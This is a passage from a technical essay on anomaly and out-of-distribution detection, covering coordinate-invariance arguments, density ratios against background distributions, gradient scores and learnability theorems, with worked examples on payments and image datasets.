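A bad instrument is not an argument against the principle, but suppose the scientists replace it with one that measures the state directly. Density scoring now finds the sparse interval, because its density is half the density elsewhere. A detector that satisfies the principle still cannot find it, because its verdicts on states must match its verdicts on percentiles. The percentile data are the same in all ten cases, so the detector has to flag the same set of percentiles in each.

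On the percentile scale, the sparse interval has a width of 1/19. It runs from 0 to 1/19 if it is the first of the ten, from 2/19 to 3/19 if it is the second, and so on up to the tenth, which runs from 18/19 to 1. These ten ranges don't overlap. A detector that flags 5% of normal data flags 5% of the scale, so averaged over the ten cases it can cover at most 9.5% of the sparse interval. Abu Zaid derives a related limit on precision, the share of the flagged length that lies in the sparse interval. With n candidate intervals, the average precision is at most 2/n, which is 20% for ten intervals and 2% for a hundred.

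Abu Zaid generalizes this to every detector that satisfies the principle, assuming that its result with unlimited data depends only on the distribution. The Knothe–Rosenblatt map takes any suitable distribution P to the uniform distribution on the cube. Let O be the set that the detector flags when the data are uniform on the cube. By the principle, the set it flags for P must be the one that the map carries to O. O does not depend on P, so the designer has in effect chosen it before seeing any data. For a single quantity, O is a list of percentiles, and the data only determine which values they correspond to.

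The rule "flag the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%" satisfies the principle because a continuous, invertible map of a line either keeps the order of the points or reverses it, and the rule flags the same points either way. "Flag the highest 5%" doesn't satisfy it. If an accountant records profits as negative losses, the highest values become the lowest, and the rule flags different companies. The flagged percentiles must therefore be symmetric about the median, but that is the only restriction, so a rule that flags the middle 5% also satisfies the principle.

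Preset percentiles can miss anomalies that look obvious on a graph. Suppose a machine runs at about 80 degrees and cools to about 20 when idle, and a handful of readings fall near 50. A rule that flags only the highest and lowest percentiles misses these readings because they rank in the middle. Adding a preset band of middle percentiles wouldn't fix this, because the percentile of a 50-degree reading depends on how often the machine is idle. It is near the 30th if the machine is idle 30% of the time, and near the 60th if it is idle 60% of the time. Density scoring on the temperatures would find the sparse region around 50 degrees in both cases.

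### With two or more coordinates, every point or none

Even preset percentiles are unavailable once the data have more than one coordinate. Le Lan and Dinh use their point swap to argue against density scoring and typicality, but the map in their proof also affects every other rule that depends only on the distribution of normal data.

1. Take any two points a and b in the interior of the support. There is a continuous, invertible map f that sends a to b and b to a, and leaves the distribution as it was, so f(P) = P.
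2. A detector that someone applies afresh after the swap therefore receives the same distribution as before and flags the same set: A(f(P)) = A(P).
3. The principle says that A(f(P)) = f(A(P)). Together with step 2, this gives A(P) = f(A(P)), so the swap carries the flagged set exactly onto itself.
4. If a is in the flagged set, its image b must be in it too. The same holds the other way round, so a and b get the same verdict.

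These steps work for any two points in the interior, so the detector must flag every interior point or none. The edge of a convex region has zero probability when the data have a density, so the false alarm rate is either 100% or 0%.

This is much stronger than the finding that density scoring and typicality break the principle, because it also rules out any replacement that uses only the normal distribution. Replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a score doesn't help, because by the same steps the score must be equal at a and b, and hence at every interior point. Its AUROC against interior anomalies is therefore 0.5. Flagging points at random could still achieve a 5% false alarm rate, but it would catch only 5% of the anomalies.

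In two dimensions, a rule with preset percentiles can give different verdicts when the coordinates change. Suppose people are described by height and weight, and a rule flags those whose height is in the lowest or highest 2.5%. This rule has the form that Abu Zaid's result requires, with O consisting of two strips of the square. But listing weight before height is also a continuous, invertible change of coordinates, and after it the rule flags the lightest and heaviest people instead. Every invariant detector must meet Abu Zaid's condition, but with two or more coordinates, the swap also forces O to contain either all of the cube's interior or none of it.

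Restricting the principle to smooth maps, to exclude the kinks that merely continuous ones can have, doesn't help if the density is itself smooth. The angle by which the swap turns each ring can vary as smoothly with distance as anyone likes.

The argument requires the density to be positive throughout a convex support. Without that condition, some useful rules obey the principle. A detector can flag everything outside the support, which is where Zhang and colleagues think images of house numbers lie. It can also flag isolated regions that hold little probability. If normal data fall in two regions with nothing between them, and one holds 3% of the probability, that region stays separate and keeps its 3% under every continuous, invertible change of coordinates. A rule that flags isolated regions holding less than 5% therefore always flags it.

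Both rules depend on regions of exactly zero density. A flow such as Glow has none, so no point is outside the support, no part of the support is an island, and neither rule flags anything.

### Invariance under some changes only

Since the full principle allows so little, one could apply it to only some coordinate changes. Shell No5 suggests choosing these to fit the problem. If a system has known symmetries, the density should respect those and need not respect others, so p(g·x) = p(x) for every transformation g in the chosen group.

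The example is a system of particles that can drift and turn freely, such as a molecule of three atoms. Of the molecule's nine coordinates, three give its position, three give its orientation, and three describe its shape, for example as the distances between the atoms. A density that respects the symmetry stays the same when the molecule is moved or rotated, so it depends only on the shape. A detector that uses this density will not flag a molecule merely for facing an unusual way.

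This requirement compares two observations in one coordinate system, whereas Le Lan and Dinh's principle compares one observation in two coordinate systems. The principle implies the requirement when the distribution itself has the symmetry. If molecules face every direction equally often, a rotation leaves their distribution unchanged, just as the point swap does. The four steps above then show that a detector whose verdicts stay the same when the coordinate system is rotated must treat a molecule and its rotated copy alike.

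A detector can still be useful if its verdicts only have to stay the same under rotations, rather than under every continuous, invertible change of coordinates. The continuous, invertible maps that preserve a distribution can move any interior point to any other, so a detector unaffected by all of them must treat every interior point alike. Rotating a standard two-dimensional Gaussian about its centre only moves each point around a circle, so a detector unaffected by rotations can still treat different circles differently. It could flag the points more than 2.45 from the centre or those within 0.32 of it, and either group makes up 5% of the data. Rotations don't affect either rule, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

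Choosing a symmetry also means deciding which differences don't matter. A gas molecule's orientation is usually irrelevant, but a traffic camera system should flag a car on its roof, and a detector designed to ignore rotations would miss it. The rotation is the same in both cases, so the designer cannot use geometry to decide whether to ignore it.

We could require a detector's verdict to stay the same only under a limited set of coordinate changes, such as changes of units. Scoring by the exact density meets this requirement if the set contains only invertible linear maps, but fails if it also includes logarithms, as Kasieczka and colleagues found with jet masses.

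One could therefore require a detector to give the same verdicts after someone applies any increasing function to a single column. A detector can meet this requirement by replacing each value with its percentile within its column and scoring density in those percentiles. A jet has the same percentile in mass as in the logarithm of mass, so with exact densities the detector would flag the same events whichever of the two it was given.

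In the physicists' artificial test with two overlapping clouds, using percentiles reduced density scoring to guessing. Converting each percentile to the value it would have on a bell curve avoids this. Applying any increasing function to a column still leaves the verdicts unchanged, but on these data the conversion restores the original coordinates and an AUROC of 0.70. Two detectors can thus meet the same invariance requirement and perform very differently, and this requirement gives no reason to prefer the better one. Both also depend on the choice of columns, so replacing two jet masses with their sum and difference can change the verdicts.

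### What has to come from outside the distribution

The two positions are closer than Abu Zaid's rejection of the principle suggests. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that knowing which representations suit density-based methods requires prior knowledge, for example about how anomalies are distributed. Abu Zaid rejects the principle as a rule for detectors but wants the problem to be defined without reference to coordinates, so that the correct answer is the same in every coordinate system even when a detector's answer is not.

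Shell No5 traces the disagreement to two meanings of "anomaly". If an anomaly is defined as a point with low density in the coordinates of the original recording, a perfect density model in those coordinates finds every one, and there is no reason to expect the same result in other coordinates. If being an anomaly is instead a hidden property of the object, it is more reasonable to expect the same verdict in every coordinate system. But the task is then classification without labels, and the original coordinates offer no better guarantee of success than any others.

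With either meaning, the four steps show that for data with several coordinates and no gaps, a detector that flags some interior points and passes others must either break the principle or use information that the distribution of normal data doesn't contain. To preserve the principle, that information must change with the data when the coordinates change. A second distribution for comparison meets this condition because the stretching factor cancels in the ratio of the two densities.

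Fixing the base measure also makes the verdict the same in every coordinate system. Le Lan and Dinh attribute the change in density to a change in how volume is measured, and one can choose not to make that change. In the example with Z and X = exp(Z), the person who records X could measure lengths as they are in Z. At z = −1, a short interval of X is 2.718 times as long when measured in Z, so the density of 0.658 per unit of X becomes 0.658 / 2.718 = 0.242, the density in Z. Applying this correction at every point makes density scoring flag the same outcomes on X as on Z. But the two people now agree only because they both chose Z as the right scale, and the distribution doesn't determine that choice.

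Sorting inputs into categories can also keep the verdicts the same in every coordinate system. Le Lan and Dinh point out that reparametrization doesn't affect methods that use the probability of whole regions, as long as someone has deliberately chosen those regions beforehand. A bank might sort payments by country and type of shop, then flag any payment from a category that holds fewer than one payment in a thousand. Taking the logarithm of the amounts doesn't change the verdicts, because each payment stays in its category. But the verdicts do depend on how the bank chooses the categories. If it merges all foreign countries into one, a payment from a country that its customers almost never visit will pass.

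## What does a low-density threshold assume about the anomalies?

A detector can flag the same anomalies in every coordinate system if someone fixes the base measure, or if it compares normal data with a second distribution. These two remedies are closely related because density scoring already compares normal data with a base measure, usually one that nobody chose.

### A density is already a ratio

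A density p = dP/dμ is the derivative of the data distribution P with respect to a base measure μ, which is usually volume. Le Lan and Dinh point out that a change of coordinates affects only μ.

The denominator can be any known distribution μ, not just volume. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) use this general form in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* and flag the points where the resulting density h is at or below a threshold ρ. They write that "anomalies are actually modeled by both µ and ρ". Many popular methods, such as Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly take μ to be uniform, so the user chooses only ρ.

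Steinwart and colleagues also show that a density threshold solves a classification problem. The problem is to separate real data, labeled normal, from artificial points drawn from μ, labeled anomalous, with the two groups weighted in the proportion 1 to ρ. The most accurate classifier labels a point normal exactly where h is above ρ. If μ is uniform, the artificial anomalies are spread evenly over the whole space. Practitioners had long trained detectors on artificial anomalies as a rule of thumb, and this result shows what such a detector learns.

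If μ has density q in the same coordinates in which normal data has density p, then h = p/q. An invertible map f divides both densities by the same Jacobian determinant, so the ratio stays the same:

(p(x) / |det J(x)|) / (q(x) / |det J(x)|) = p(x) / q(x).

A distribution that plays the part of q is a background distribution, a guess at how anomalies, or data in general, are distributed. (Particle physicists use "background" for the normal events, which are on the other side of this ratio.)

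### From the ratio to the probability of an anomaly

Suppose q really is the distribution of the anomalies. The contamination model, which appliedAI TransferLab attributes to Huber, treats incoming data as a mixture. A fraction α of inputs are anomalies with density q, and the rest are normal with density p. By Bayes' rule,

P(anomaly | x) = αq(x) / (αq(x) + (1 − α)p(x)).

A change of coordinates divides all three terms by |det J(x)|. This factor cancels, so the probability is the same in every coordinate system. If 1% of inputs are anomalies, a point where q equals p has a 1% chance of being an anomaly, and a point where q is 99 times p has a 50% chance. Changing α changes these probabilities but not how the points rank, which depends only on q/p.

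Ranking by q/p also catches the most anomalies for a given false alarm rate. Suppose a bank can tolerate false alarms on 5% of legitimate payments, and it divides the space of payments into many small regions. Flagging a region catches the fraud in it but also raises false alarms on its legitimate payments. The bank should therefore start with the region that has the most fraud per legitimate payment, which is where q/p is highest, and work down until it reaches 5%. Any other selection with the same false alarm rate replaces some of these regions with ones that have less fraud per legitimate payment, so it cannot catch more. This is the reasoning behind the Neyman–Pearson lemma. It applies at every false alarm rate, so no score has a higher AUROC than q/p, provided that q is right.

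### When low density is the best possible score

If q is constant, q/p is highest where p is lowest, so density scoring gives the best possible ranking. Järve and colleagues trace this idea to Bishop, who justified a low-density threshold for novel inputs spread uniformly over a region. They extend it from a single decision to the whole ranking. If anomalies are uniform in the chosen coordinates, no detector can have a higher AUROC than density scoring.

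Their derivation also gives a more general condition. Density scoring is optimal if q/p depends on x only through p, so that

q(x) = p(x) × g(p(x))

for some function g. Points with equal normal density must then have equal anomaly density too. For low density to indicate an anomaly, g must also fall as p rises. A uniform q is one solution among many.

Three kinds of anomaly show how the condition works when normal data follow a standard Gaussian:

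- **Same centre, twice the standard deviation.** Here q/p = ½ exp(3z²/8), which grows with distance from the centre. Density scoring is optimal, even though these anomalies are most common at the peak of the normal data.
- **Same centre, half the standard deviation.** Here q/p = 2 exp(−3z²/2), which shrinks with distance. The ratio still depends only on p, but g rises with p, so density scoring produces the worst possible ranking.
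- **Same spread, centred at 1.** Normal density is equal at z = 2 and z = −2, but anomalies are about 55 times as dense at z = 2. No score based on p alone can use that difference, which is why density scoring reached only 0.70 on the physicists' overlapping clouds when 0.84 was possible.

The theorem requires a bounded region because a uniform distribution cannot cover an infinite line, where any positive constant density would integrate to infinity instead of 1. This restriction matters little in practice if the region contains nearly all the normal data.

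TransferLab lists looser assumptions that people use to justify density scoring: anomalies overlap little with normal data, are rare, and are not too concentrated in space. The last assumption depends on the choice of coordinates, since the same anomalies may be spread out in one coordinate system and tightly packed in another. Overlap can be measured without reference to coordinates.

*Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) describes the cases in which the low-density rule is optimal as "extremely unlikely". It also notes that the rule can perform arbitrarily badly when anomalies are far from uniform and overlap substantially with normal data.

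The uniform assumption is very strange for photographs. A picture whose 3,072 values are independent and uniform is coloured static, so a density threshold on pixels is ideal for finding static among photographs. House numbers look nothing like static. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* that all the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset fit into a set of smooth images that takes up only 10⁻¹¹⁶ of the volume of image space, so uniform sampling would produce an image from that set about once in 10¹¹⁶ draws.

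### Choosing coordinates means choosing a background

Järve and colleagues conjecture that one can always find coordinates in which the anomalies are uniform, and leave the question to future work. The Knothe–Rosenblatt map provides such coordinates for any q that meets its conditions, such as a positive density on a convex support:

1. Build the map from the background q instead of from the normal data. Each coordinate becomes its percentile in the background, given the coordinates before it.
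2. The background now fills a cube evenly, and the Jacobian determinant of the map at x is q(x).
3. By the change-of-variables formula, the density of normal data in the new coordinates is p(x)/q(x).

Density scoring in these coordinates therefore gives exactly the same ranking as the ratio p/q does in any coordinates.

Conversely, choosing coordinates implies a background. In the coordinates y = f(x), the density of normal data is p(x)/|det J(x)|, so |det J(x)| takes the place of q(x). If the new space has finite volume, dividing |det J(x)| by that volume gives the probability density, in the old coordinates, of points spread evenly over the new space. If the volume is infinite, the implied background has no finite total, but the ratio still ranks points in the same way. Several coordinate systems can share a background, because a further map that preserves volume leaves the ratio unchanged.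 For density scoring, though, choosing coordinates is equivalent to choosing a background.

This explains several of the earlier failures. Converting normal data to percentiles makes the background identical to the normal data, so the ratio is 1 everywhere and no point looks more anomalous than another. The map that gave the peak of the bell curve the lowest density had a stretching factor of p², so its implied anomalies follow a narrower bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.71, and flagging the peak is the right way to find them. The physicists' tanh(x + 2) is steepest at x = −2, so the implied anomalies are on the opposite side of the normal data from the real ones at 1.

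People can also judge a choice of scale by the anomalies it implies. Scoring density on jet masses treats an anomaly as ten times as likely to fall between 500 and 1,000 GeV as between 50 and 100 GeV. Scoring density on the logarithms of the masses treats the two ranges as equally likely. A physicist may well have an opinion about which assumption is more realistic, even without one about which scale to use.

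Colour pictures involve a similar choice, because programs can record a pixel as amounts of red, green and blue or as hue, saturation and brightness. Colours spread evenly over hue, saturation and brightness include far more dark and greyish ones than colours spread evenly over red, green and blue. Dauncey and colleagues calculated that this conversion shifts the likelihoods of 20 CIFAR-10 images by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension. It can therefore change the difference between two images from the same dataset by 1.58 bits per dimension, more than the 1.08-bit difference between Glow's average scores for CIFAR-10 and house numbers.

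### Two backgrounds for the same payments

Suppose legitimate card payments start at €1 and average €51, with density 0.02 × exp(−(x − 1)/50) per euro at amount x. Everyone at the bank agrees on this density, but they disagree about how fraud amounts are distributed. Some assume a flat background, with fraud spread evenly between €1 and €1,000, so the density of fraud is q = 1/999 per euro. Others assume a logarithmic background, with a third of fraud in each of the ranges €1 to €10, €10 to €100, and €100 to €1,000, so q = 1/(6.91x).

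| Payment | Density of legitimate payments | p/q, flat background | p/q, logarithmic background |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 | 0.0196 | 19.6 | 0.27 |
| €50 | 0.0075 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| €200 | 0.00037 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| €400 | 0.0000068 | 0.0068 | 0.019 |

The lower the ratio, the more suspicious the payment. With the flat background, €2 is the least suspicious amount in the table. With the logarithmic background, it is more suspicious than €200. If the bank accepts false alarms on 5% of legitimate payments, it flags everything above about €151 with the flat background, and payments below €2.90 or above €219 with the logarithmic one. The bank would therefore catch a thief who tests a stolen card with a €2 purchase only if it used the logarithmic background, and a theft of €200 only if it used the flat one.

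Nobody at the bank has to mention a background to end up with one of these detectors. Density scoring on the amount in euros gives the flat one, and density scoring on its logarithm gives the other. The cost of choosing wrongly depends on what fraud is really like, as these AUROCs show:

| Density scoring on | Fraud follows the flat background | Fraud follows the logarithmic background |
|---|---|---|
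| Amounts | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Logarithms of amounts | 0.91 | 0.75 |

If fraud is flat, the detector does 4 percentage points worse with logarithms than with amounts. But with amounts, it does no better than guessing if fraud is logarithmic, even though its model of legitimate payments is perfect.

Choosing a threshold also involves an assumption about how common fraud is. With the flat background, p/q is almost exactly 1 at €151, so ρ is 1 in Steinwart and colleagues' classification problem, which corresponds to as many fraudulent payments as legitimate ones. If only 1% of payments are fraudulent, a payment of €151 has a 1% chance of being fraud, and flagging it makes sense only if missing a fraud costs at least about 99 times as much as a false alarm.

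### Backgrounds in use

For images, researchers have tried several replacements for the uniform background, including a noisy version of the normal data, made for instance by replacing some pixels with random values. The ratio then cancels whatever the clean and noisy images have in common, such as a plain backdrop. But Dauncey and colleagues point out that drawing the new pixel values uniformly makes the background depend on volume again. The ratio still doesn't depend on coordinates once the background is fixed, but values that are uniform on one brightness scale are not uniform on another, so two laboratories that follow the same recipe on images recorded on different scales will build different backgrounds.

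A file compressor can also serve as the background model q. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation*, explain that lossless formats such as PNG predict each pixel from its neighbours, so the compressed file's length is roughly the image's negative log-likelihood under a model of local texture. Adding that length to the log-likelihood from a generative model p, in the same units, gives the logarithm of p/q. Smooth images get a high likelihood under p for being smooth, but they also compress to short files, which offsets it.

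A third option is a broader collection that contains the normal data. If the normal images show horses, the background might be images of animals in general. The detector then uses what distinguishes horses from other animals and ignores what all animal photographs share.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues estimated the ratio without training a generative model. They trained a classifier to distinguish normal images from an equal number of background images. Its estimated odds that an image is normal approximate p/q. They compared a local background with a broad one. The local background consisted of pieces cropped from the normal images and enlarged to full size, which keeps the texture but loses the overall layout. The broad background came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a very large and varied collection. They also mixed normal images into both backgrounds, which doesn't change the ideal ranking.

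The table gives their AUROCs, averaged over five runs. LSUN is a collection of photographs of rooms and other scenes.

| Normal images | Anomalies | Local background | Broad background |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.980 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.547 | 0.859 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.370 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.583 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.982 | 0.879 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.477 | 0.644 |
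| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.950 | 0.838 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.385 | 0.905 |

The local background did very well on house numbers, but testing on those alone would have been misleading. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, it did worse than guessing on LSUN, yet the same method reached 0.950 on LSUN with CIFAR-100 as the normal data. The broad background was better on most pairs of normal and anomalous datasets, but not all.

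Some of these differences may come from the classifier rather than the background. Where neither normal nor background images occur, the ratio is undefined and the classifier has no examples to learn from, so its output there is arbitrary. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues added the same kind of noise to both sets of images so that both densities were positive everywhere, which made the AUROC much steadier during training. If only one set had noise, the classifier could tell the sets apart by detecting the noise.

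Choosing a background is hardest when nobody knows how the data reached its present form, as TransferLab observes, because people have to specify the background in whatever coordinates they are given. Blanchard and colleagues avoid the guess by using a second sample of unlabelled data from the stream that the detector will monitor. If a fraction π of that stream is anomalous, its density u satisfies

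u(x)/p(x) = (1 − π) + π × q(x)/p(x).

The right-hand side rises with q/p, so ranking points by u/p gives the same order as ranking them by q/p. A classifier trained to separate known normal data from the unlabelled sample, like the physicists' weakly supervised one, can therefore learn the best possible ranking without labelled anomalies or knowledge of π. It can also find anomalies where normal data are dense. One such anomaly would look normal, but many together make the unlabelled sample denser there than normal data alone would be.

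Detecting anomalies with this method becomes harder as they become rarer. Blanchard and colleagues' bound on the excess rate of missed anomalies contains a factor of 1/π, where π is the proportion of anomalies in the stream. If π is 1%, an excess error of 0.1 percentage points in separating the two samples can add up to 10 percentage points to the rate of missed anomalies. If the stream contains no anomalies, the two samples have the same distribution and the classifier's decisions may be arbitrary.

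To handle that case, Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, add a small share of uniformly distributed artificial points to the unlabelled sample. Real anomalies, if there are enough of them, outweigh these points. If there are none, the artificial points reduce the method to a density threshold. Scott and Blanchard note that any other guess about the anomalies could replace the uniform one. The method therefore falls back on an assumed background exactly when the data cannot supply one, which is always the case for a kind of anomaly that has never appeared in the stream.

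### Gradients with respect to the model's parameters

Some detectors avoid specifying a background by measuring how strongly a point would change the model if training continued on it. They compute the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the model's parameters θ, which gives the rate at which the log-likelihood of x changes with each parameter. Dauncey and colleagues expect this gradient to be small for data like the training set, because training has already fitted the parameters to such data, and large for anomalies.

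They also prove that the gradient doesn't depend on the coordinates used to represent the data. Changing coordinates subtracts log |det J(x)| from log p(x), but that term contains no model parameters, so its gradient with respect to them is zero.

The proof transforms the model along with the data, so the same set of possible distributions is rewritten in new coordinates. Training the same kind of model afresh on the new coordinates can give different scores. For example, when a Gaussian with an adjustable mean and standard deviation is fitted to the standard Gaussian variable Z, the score statistic, a standard measure of the gradient's size, is (z⁴ + 1)/2. It is 41 for z = −3 and 5.7 for z = 1.8. Transforming both the data and the model to X = exp(Z) leaves these values unchanged, but fitting a new Gaussian to X gives about 0.65 and 9.1 for the same two points, which reverses their order.

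A gradient is closely related to a density ratio. For a small change δ in the parameters,

log p_{θ+δ}(x) − log p_θ(x) ≈ δ · ∇_θ log p_θ(x).

The left-hand side is the logarithm of a ratio between the densities of two slightly different models. The gradient therefore compares normal data with many backgrounds at once, one for each direction in which the parameters can move. This replaces the explicit background with an assumption that anomalies differ from normal data in ways that changes to the model's parameters can reproduce. Dauncey and colleagues caution that the parameters often still encode assumptions about distances between data points.

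A Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions shows that, even with the density and coordinates fixed, which points are flagged depends on which parameters can move. If only the mean can move, the score statistic is the squared distance from the centre, ‖x‖². Flagging large values then gives the same results as density scoring, and the centre passes. If only the overall scale can move, the statistic is (‖x‖² − 3,072)² / 6,144, which ranks points exactly as the typicality test does. This statistic averages 1 for normal data and is 1,536 at the centre, so the centre is flagged.

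The full score statistic uses the Fisher information matrix, which corrects for the different scales of the parameters. For Dauncey and colleagues' Glow, with about 44 million parameters, that matrix would need some 7,700 terabytes, so they instead compute the squared length of the gradient separately for each layer and take its logarithm. They fit a bell curve to each layer's values on held-out normal data, and flag an input when the product of its densities under these curves is low.

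This last step is density scoring again, applied to the logarithms of the gradient lengths. Changing the images' coordinates doesn't affect it as long as the model is transformed to match, but it still assumes that anomalies are uniformly distributed over those logarithms. Scoring the lengths themselves would imply a different distribution of anomalies.

On single images scored with Glow, the gradient method had a higher AUROC than typicality on 17 of 20 pairs of datasets. With traffic signs as normal data and house numbers as anomalies, its AUROC was 0.986, compared with 0.347 for typicality. With small ImageNet pictures as normal data and faces as anomalies, the AUROCs were 0.300 and 0.286, both far worse than guessing. On CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the gradient method had an AUROC of 0.875 with Glow, compared with 0.860 for typicality, but only 0.557 with a diffusion model, compared with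 0.901.

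## Can anomalies be defined without saying which features matter?

Someone who knew how frauds or faults are distributed would hardly need to train a detector on normal data alone, so most builders would rather supply less than a background distribution, or nothing at all. Whether they can depends on whether anomaly detection is well posed, which means that the information given is enough to determine the answer. The point swap suggests that it isn't, but only for a detector that must give the same results in every coordinate system. Zhang and colleagues proved a limit that also applies to a detector that only has to work in the coordinates it has.

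### Every score misses some anomalies

Zhang and colleagues treat detection as a hypothesis test on a single input x. The null hypothesis is that x comes from P, the distribution of normal data, and the alternative is that it comes from some other, unspecified distribution Q. The detector computes a score φ(x), which its designer may build with exact knowledge of P. By Proposition 1, every such score does no better than guessing on some out-distributions. On these, it flags the same share of anomalies as of normal points at every threshold, so its AUROC is 0.5.

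For example, suppose normal data produce outcomes A and B 30% of the time each, and C and D 20% each, and an outcome's score is its probability in normal data. Anomalies produce A 60% of the time and C 40%. Normal points and anomalies then both score 0.3 in 60% of cases and 0.2 in the rest, so no threshold on the score can separate them.

The general proof does the same thing with any score:

1. Group together all inputs that have the same score.
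2. Give each group the same total probability under Q as under P.
3. Inside the groups, move some probability from one part to another, so that Q differs from P.
4. The score now has the same distribution under Q as under P, so every threshold flags equal shares of both.

Step 3 needs groups with more than one possible input, because otherwise the probability cannot be moved. The theorem would not apply to a score that gave every input a different value, but using such a score would help little. Once someone sets a threshold, the detector accepts all inputs in some region, so it misses every anomaly if they all fall there.

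For a continuous example, Zhang and colleagues apply density scoring to a standard two-dimensional Gaussian. Its density depends only on the distance from the centre, so points of equal density form circles. To make the anomalies, they move every point around its circle until it lies on the ray where both coordinates are equal and positive. For instance, the point (0.6, 0.8) moves to (0.71, 0.71), which is also at distance 1 and has the same density under P, 0.097.

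On a plot, the normal data form a round cloud and the anomalies form a straight line. But a threshold that flags points more than 2.45 from the centre flags 5% of each, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The typicality test also fails, even with batches of a thousand points, because it uses only the log-density, which has the same distribution on the line as in the cloud.

Scoring points by the difference x₁ − x₂ would catch all of these anomalies, because the difference is zero for every point on the ray and almost never exactly zero for a normal point. But this score fails on other anomalies. If we change normal points so that their coordinates sum to zero but keep the same difference, the new points lie on a line perpendicular to the ray, and x₁ − x₂ has the same distribution for them as for normal data.

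The theorem doesn't show that a given score misses the anomalies people care about, and nobody expects real anomalies to line up along a ray. But a similar failure does happen in practice. Glow trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 images nearly the same spread of likelihoods as new faces, although the two sets of pictures look nothing alike. The theorem also applies to density ratios. A density ratio is the best possible score against the background it assumes, but there are other out-distributions it fails to detect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing scores is useful only after people have agreed on which out-distributions count.

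In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) extend the proposition to show that several different out-distributions can share one distribution of scores. They also tested detectors for CIFAR-10 on several kinds of anomaly, including flipped images, butterflies and handwritten digits. AUROCs were high, but the scores of the different kinds overlapped so much that the kind was hard to tell from the score. They therefore describe each image by many statistics, taken while a diffusion model removes noise from it. An anomaly is less likely to match normal images on all of these statistics than on a single score. However, the proof above still holds when φ(x) is a list of numbers, as long as different inputs can share the same list.

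### When normal data are enough to learn from

Proposition 1 places no restriction on Q. Learning theorists ask how much one has to assume about Q before a detector trained on normal data is guaranteed to improve as the data grow. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study this question in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper. They define a problem as a pair of distributions, one for normal data and one for anomalies. The learner is given a list of possible problems and samples of normal data from one of them. Detection is learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the best achievable error at a rate that holds for every problem on the list.

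If the list contains every possible pair, detection is not learnable, because normal data and anomalies may overlap. Suppose normal readings are spread evenly from 0 to 10. In one factory, faults always give readings between 2 and 3, and in another, between 7 and 8. The two detectors receive the same training data but should flag different readings. Flagging both ranges would catch the faults in both factories, but would also raise false alarms on 20% of normal readings. With ten possible factories, one for each unit of the scale, a detector would have to flag every reading to catch the faults in all of them.

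Fang and colleagues then restrict the list to problems without overlap. Zhang and colleagues think photographs and house numbers do not overlap. Detection can still be impossible to learn. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, detection is learnable on this restricted list if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

Digital images meet that condition, but they have too many possible forms for it to help much. In a finite space where normal and anomalous inputs don't overlap, a detector can memorize every normal input it has seen and flag the rest, and with enough data it will have seen nearly everything normal. An image of CIFAR-10's size can take about 10^7,398 forms, while the dataset has 50,000 training images. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, though they find that detection is learnable when the anomalous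 images differ clearly from the normal ones in both subject and style.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, use a weaker definition of learnability, which also includes problems where the detector eventually succeeds but nobody can say in advance how much data it will need. Even under this definition, separate supports don't guarantee learnability. In each problem in their counterexample, every anomaly is the same number x between 0 and 1, and normal data never equal x. A single labelled anomaly would reveal x, but a finite sample of normal data leaves almost all numbers unseen and gives no information about which of them is x. This disproved Fang and colleagues' conjecture that detection without overlap is possible whenever the rule to be learned is simple enough for ordinary classification.

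If 10% of inputs are anomalies, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below 9% on every problem where the normal and anomalous distributions have separate supports. A detector that never flags anything has an error rate of 10%.

A learner can do better when it has more information. The table gives Garov and Chaudhuri's results for problems where normal data and anomalies do not overlap.

| What the learner also knows | What the detector accepts as normal | Learnable? |
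|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | No |
| A minimum distance between normal data and anomalies | Everything within that distance of a training point | Yes |
| A limit on how fast the density of anomalies can change | A small ball around each training point | Yes |
| A limit on how fast the density of normal data can change | Regions where the estimated density is high enough | Yes |
| The normal region is convex | – | No, in two or more dimensions |
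| The normal region is convex and the data have a density | The smallest convex region around the training points | Yes, eventually |

In the second, third and fourth rows, a limit on the size of the normal region also makes it possible to say in advance how much data is enough. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks happen to have properties of this kind.

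The guarantee in the fourth row covers a version of density scoring and, unlike the usual justification, doesn't require anomalies to be uniformly distributed. But every piece of extra knowledge in the table is about distance, smoothness or shape, so it holds in some coordinates and fails in others. For example, taking natural logarithms shrinks the gap between 100 and 110 to 0.095, but shrinks the equal gap between 1,000 and 1,010 to 0.01. A change of coordinates can also destroy convexity. Sliding each vertical line up by x₁² bends a square centred on the origin into a U shape. The smallest convex region containing the U includes its hollow, so a detector that accepts this region will accept any anomalies in the hollow. Separateness survives every continuous, invertible change of coordinates, but it is not enough on its own.

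### Dog breeds and coarse-graining

One might specify which features of the data matter, instead of describing the anomalies, and then use density to decide what is anomalous. Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that detection requires at least specifying the features. They imagine normal data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns how common each breed is will typically rate any dog as about 100 times more anomalous than any cat.

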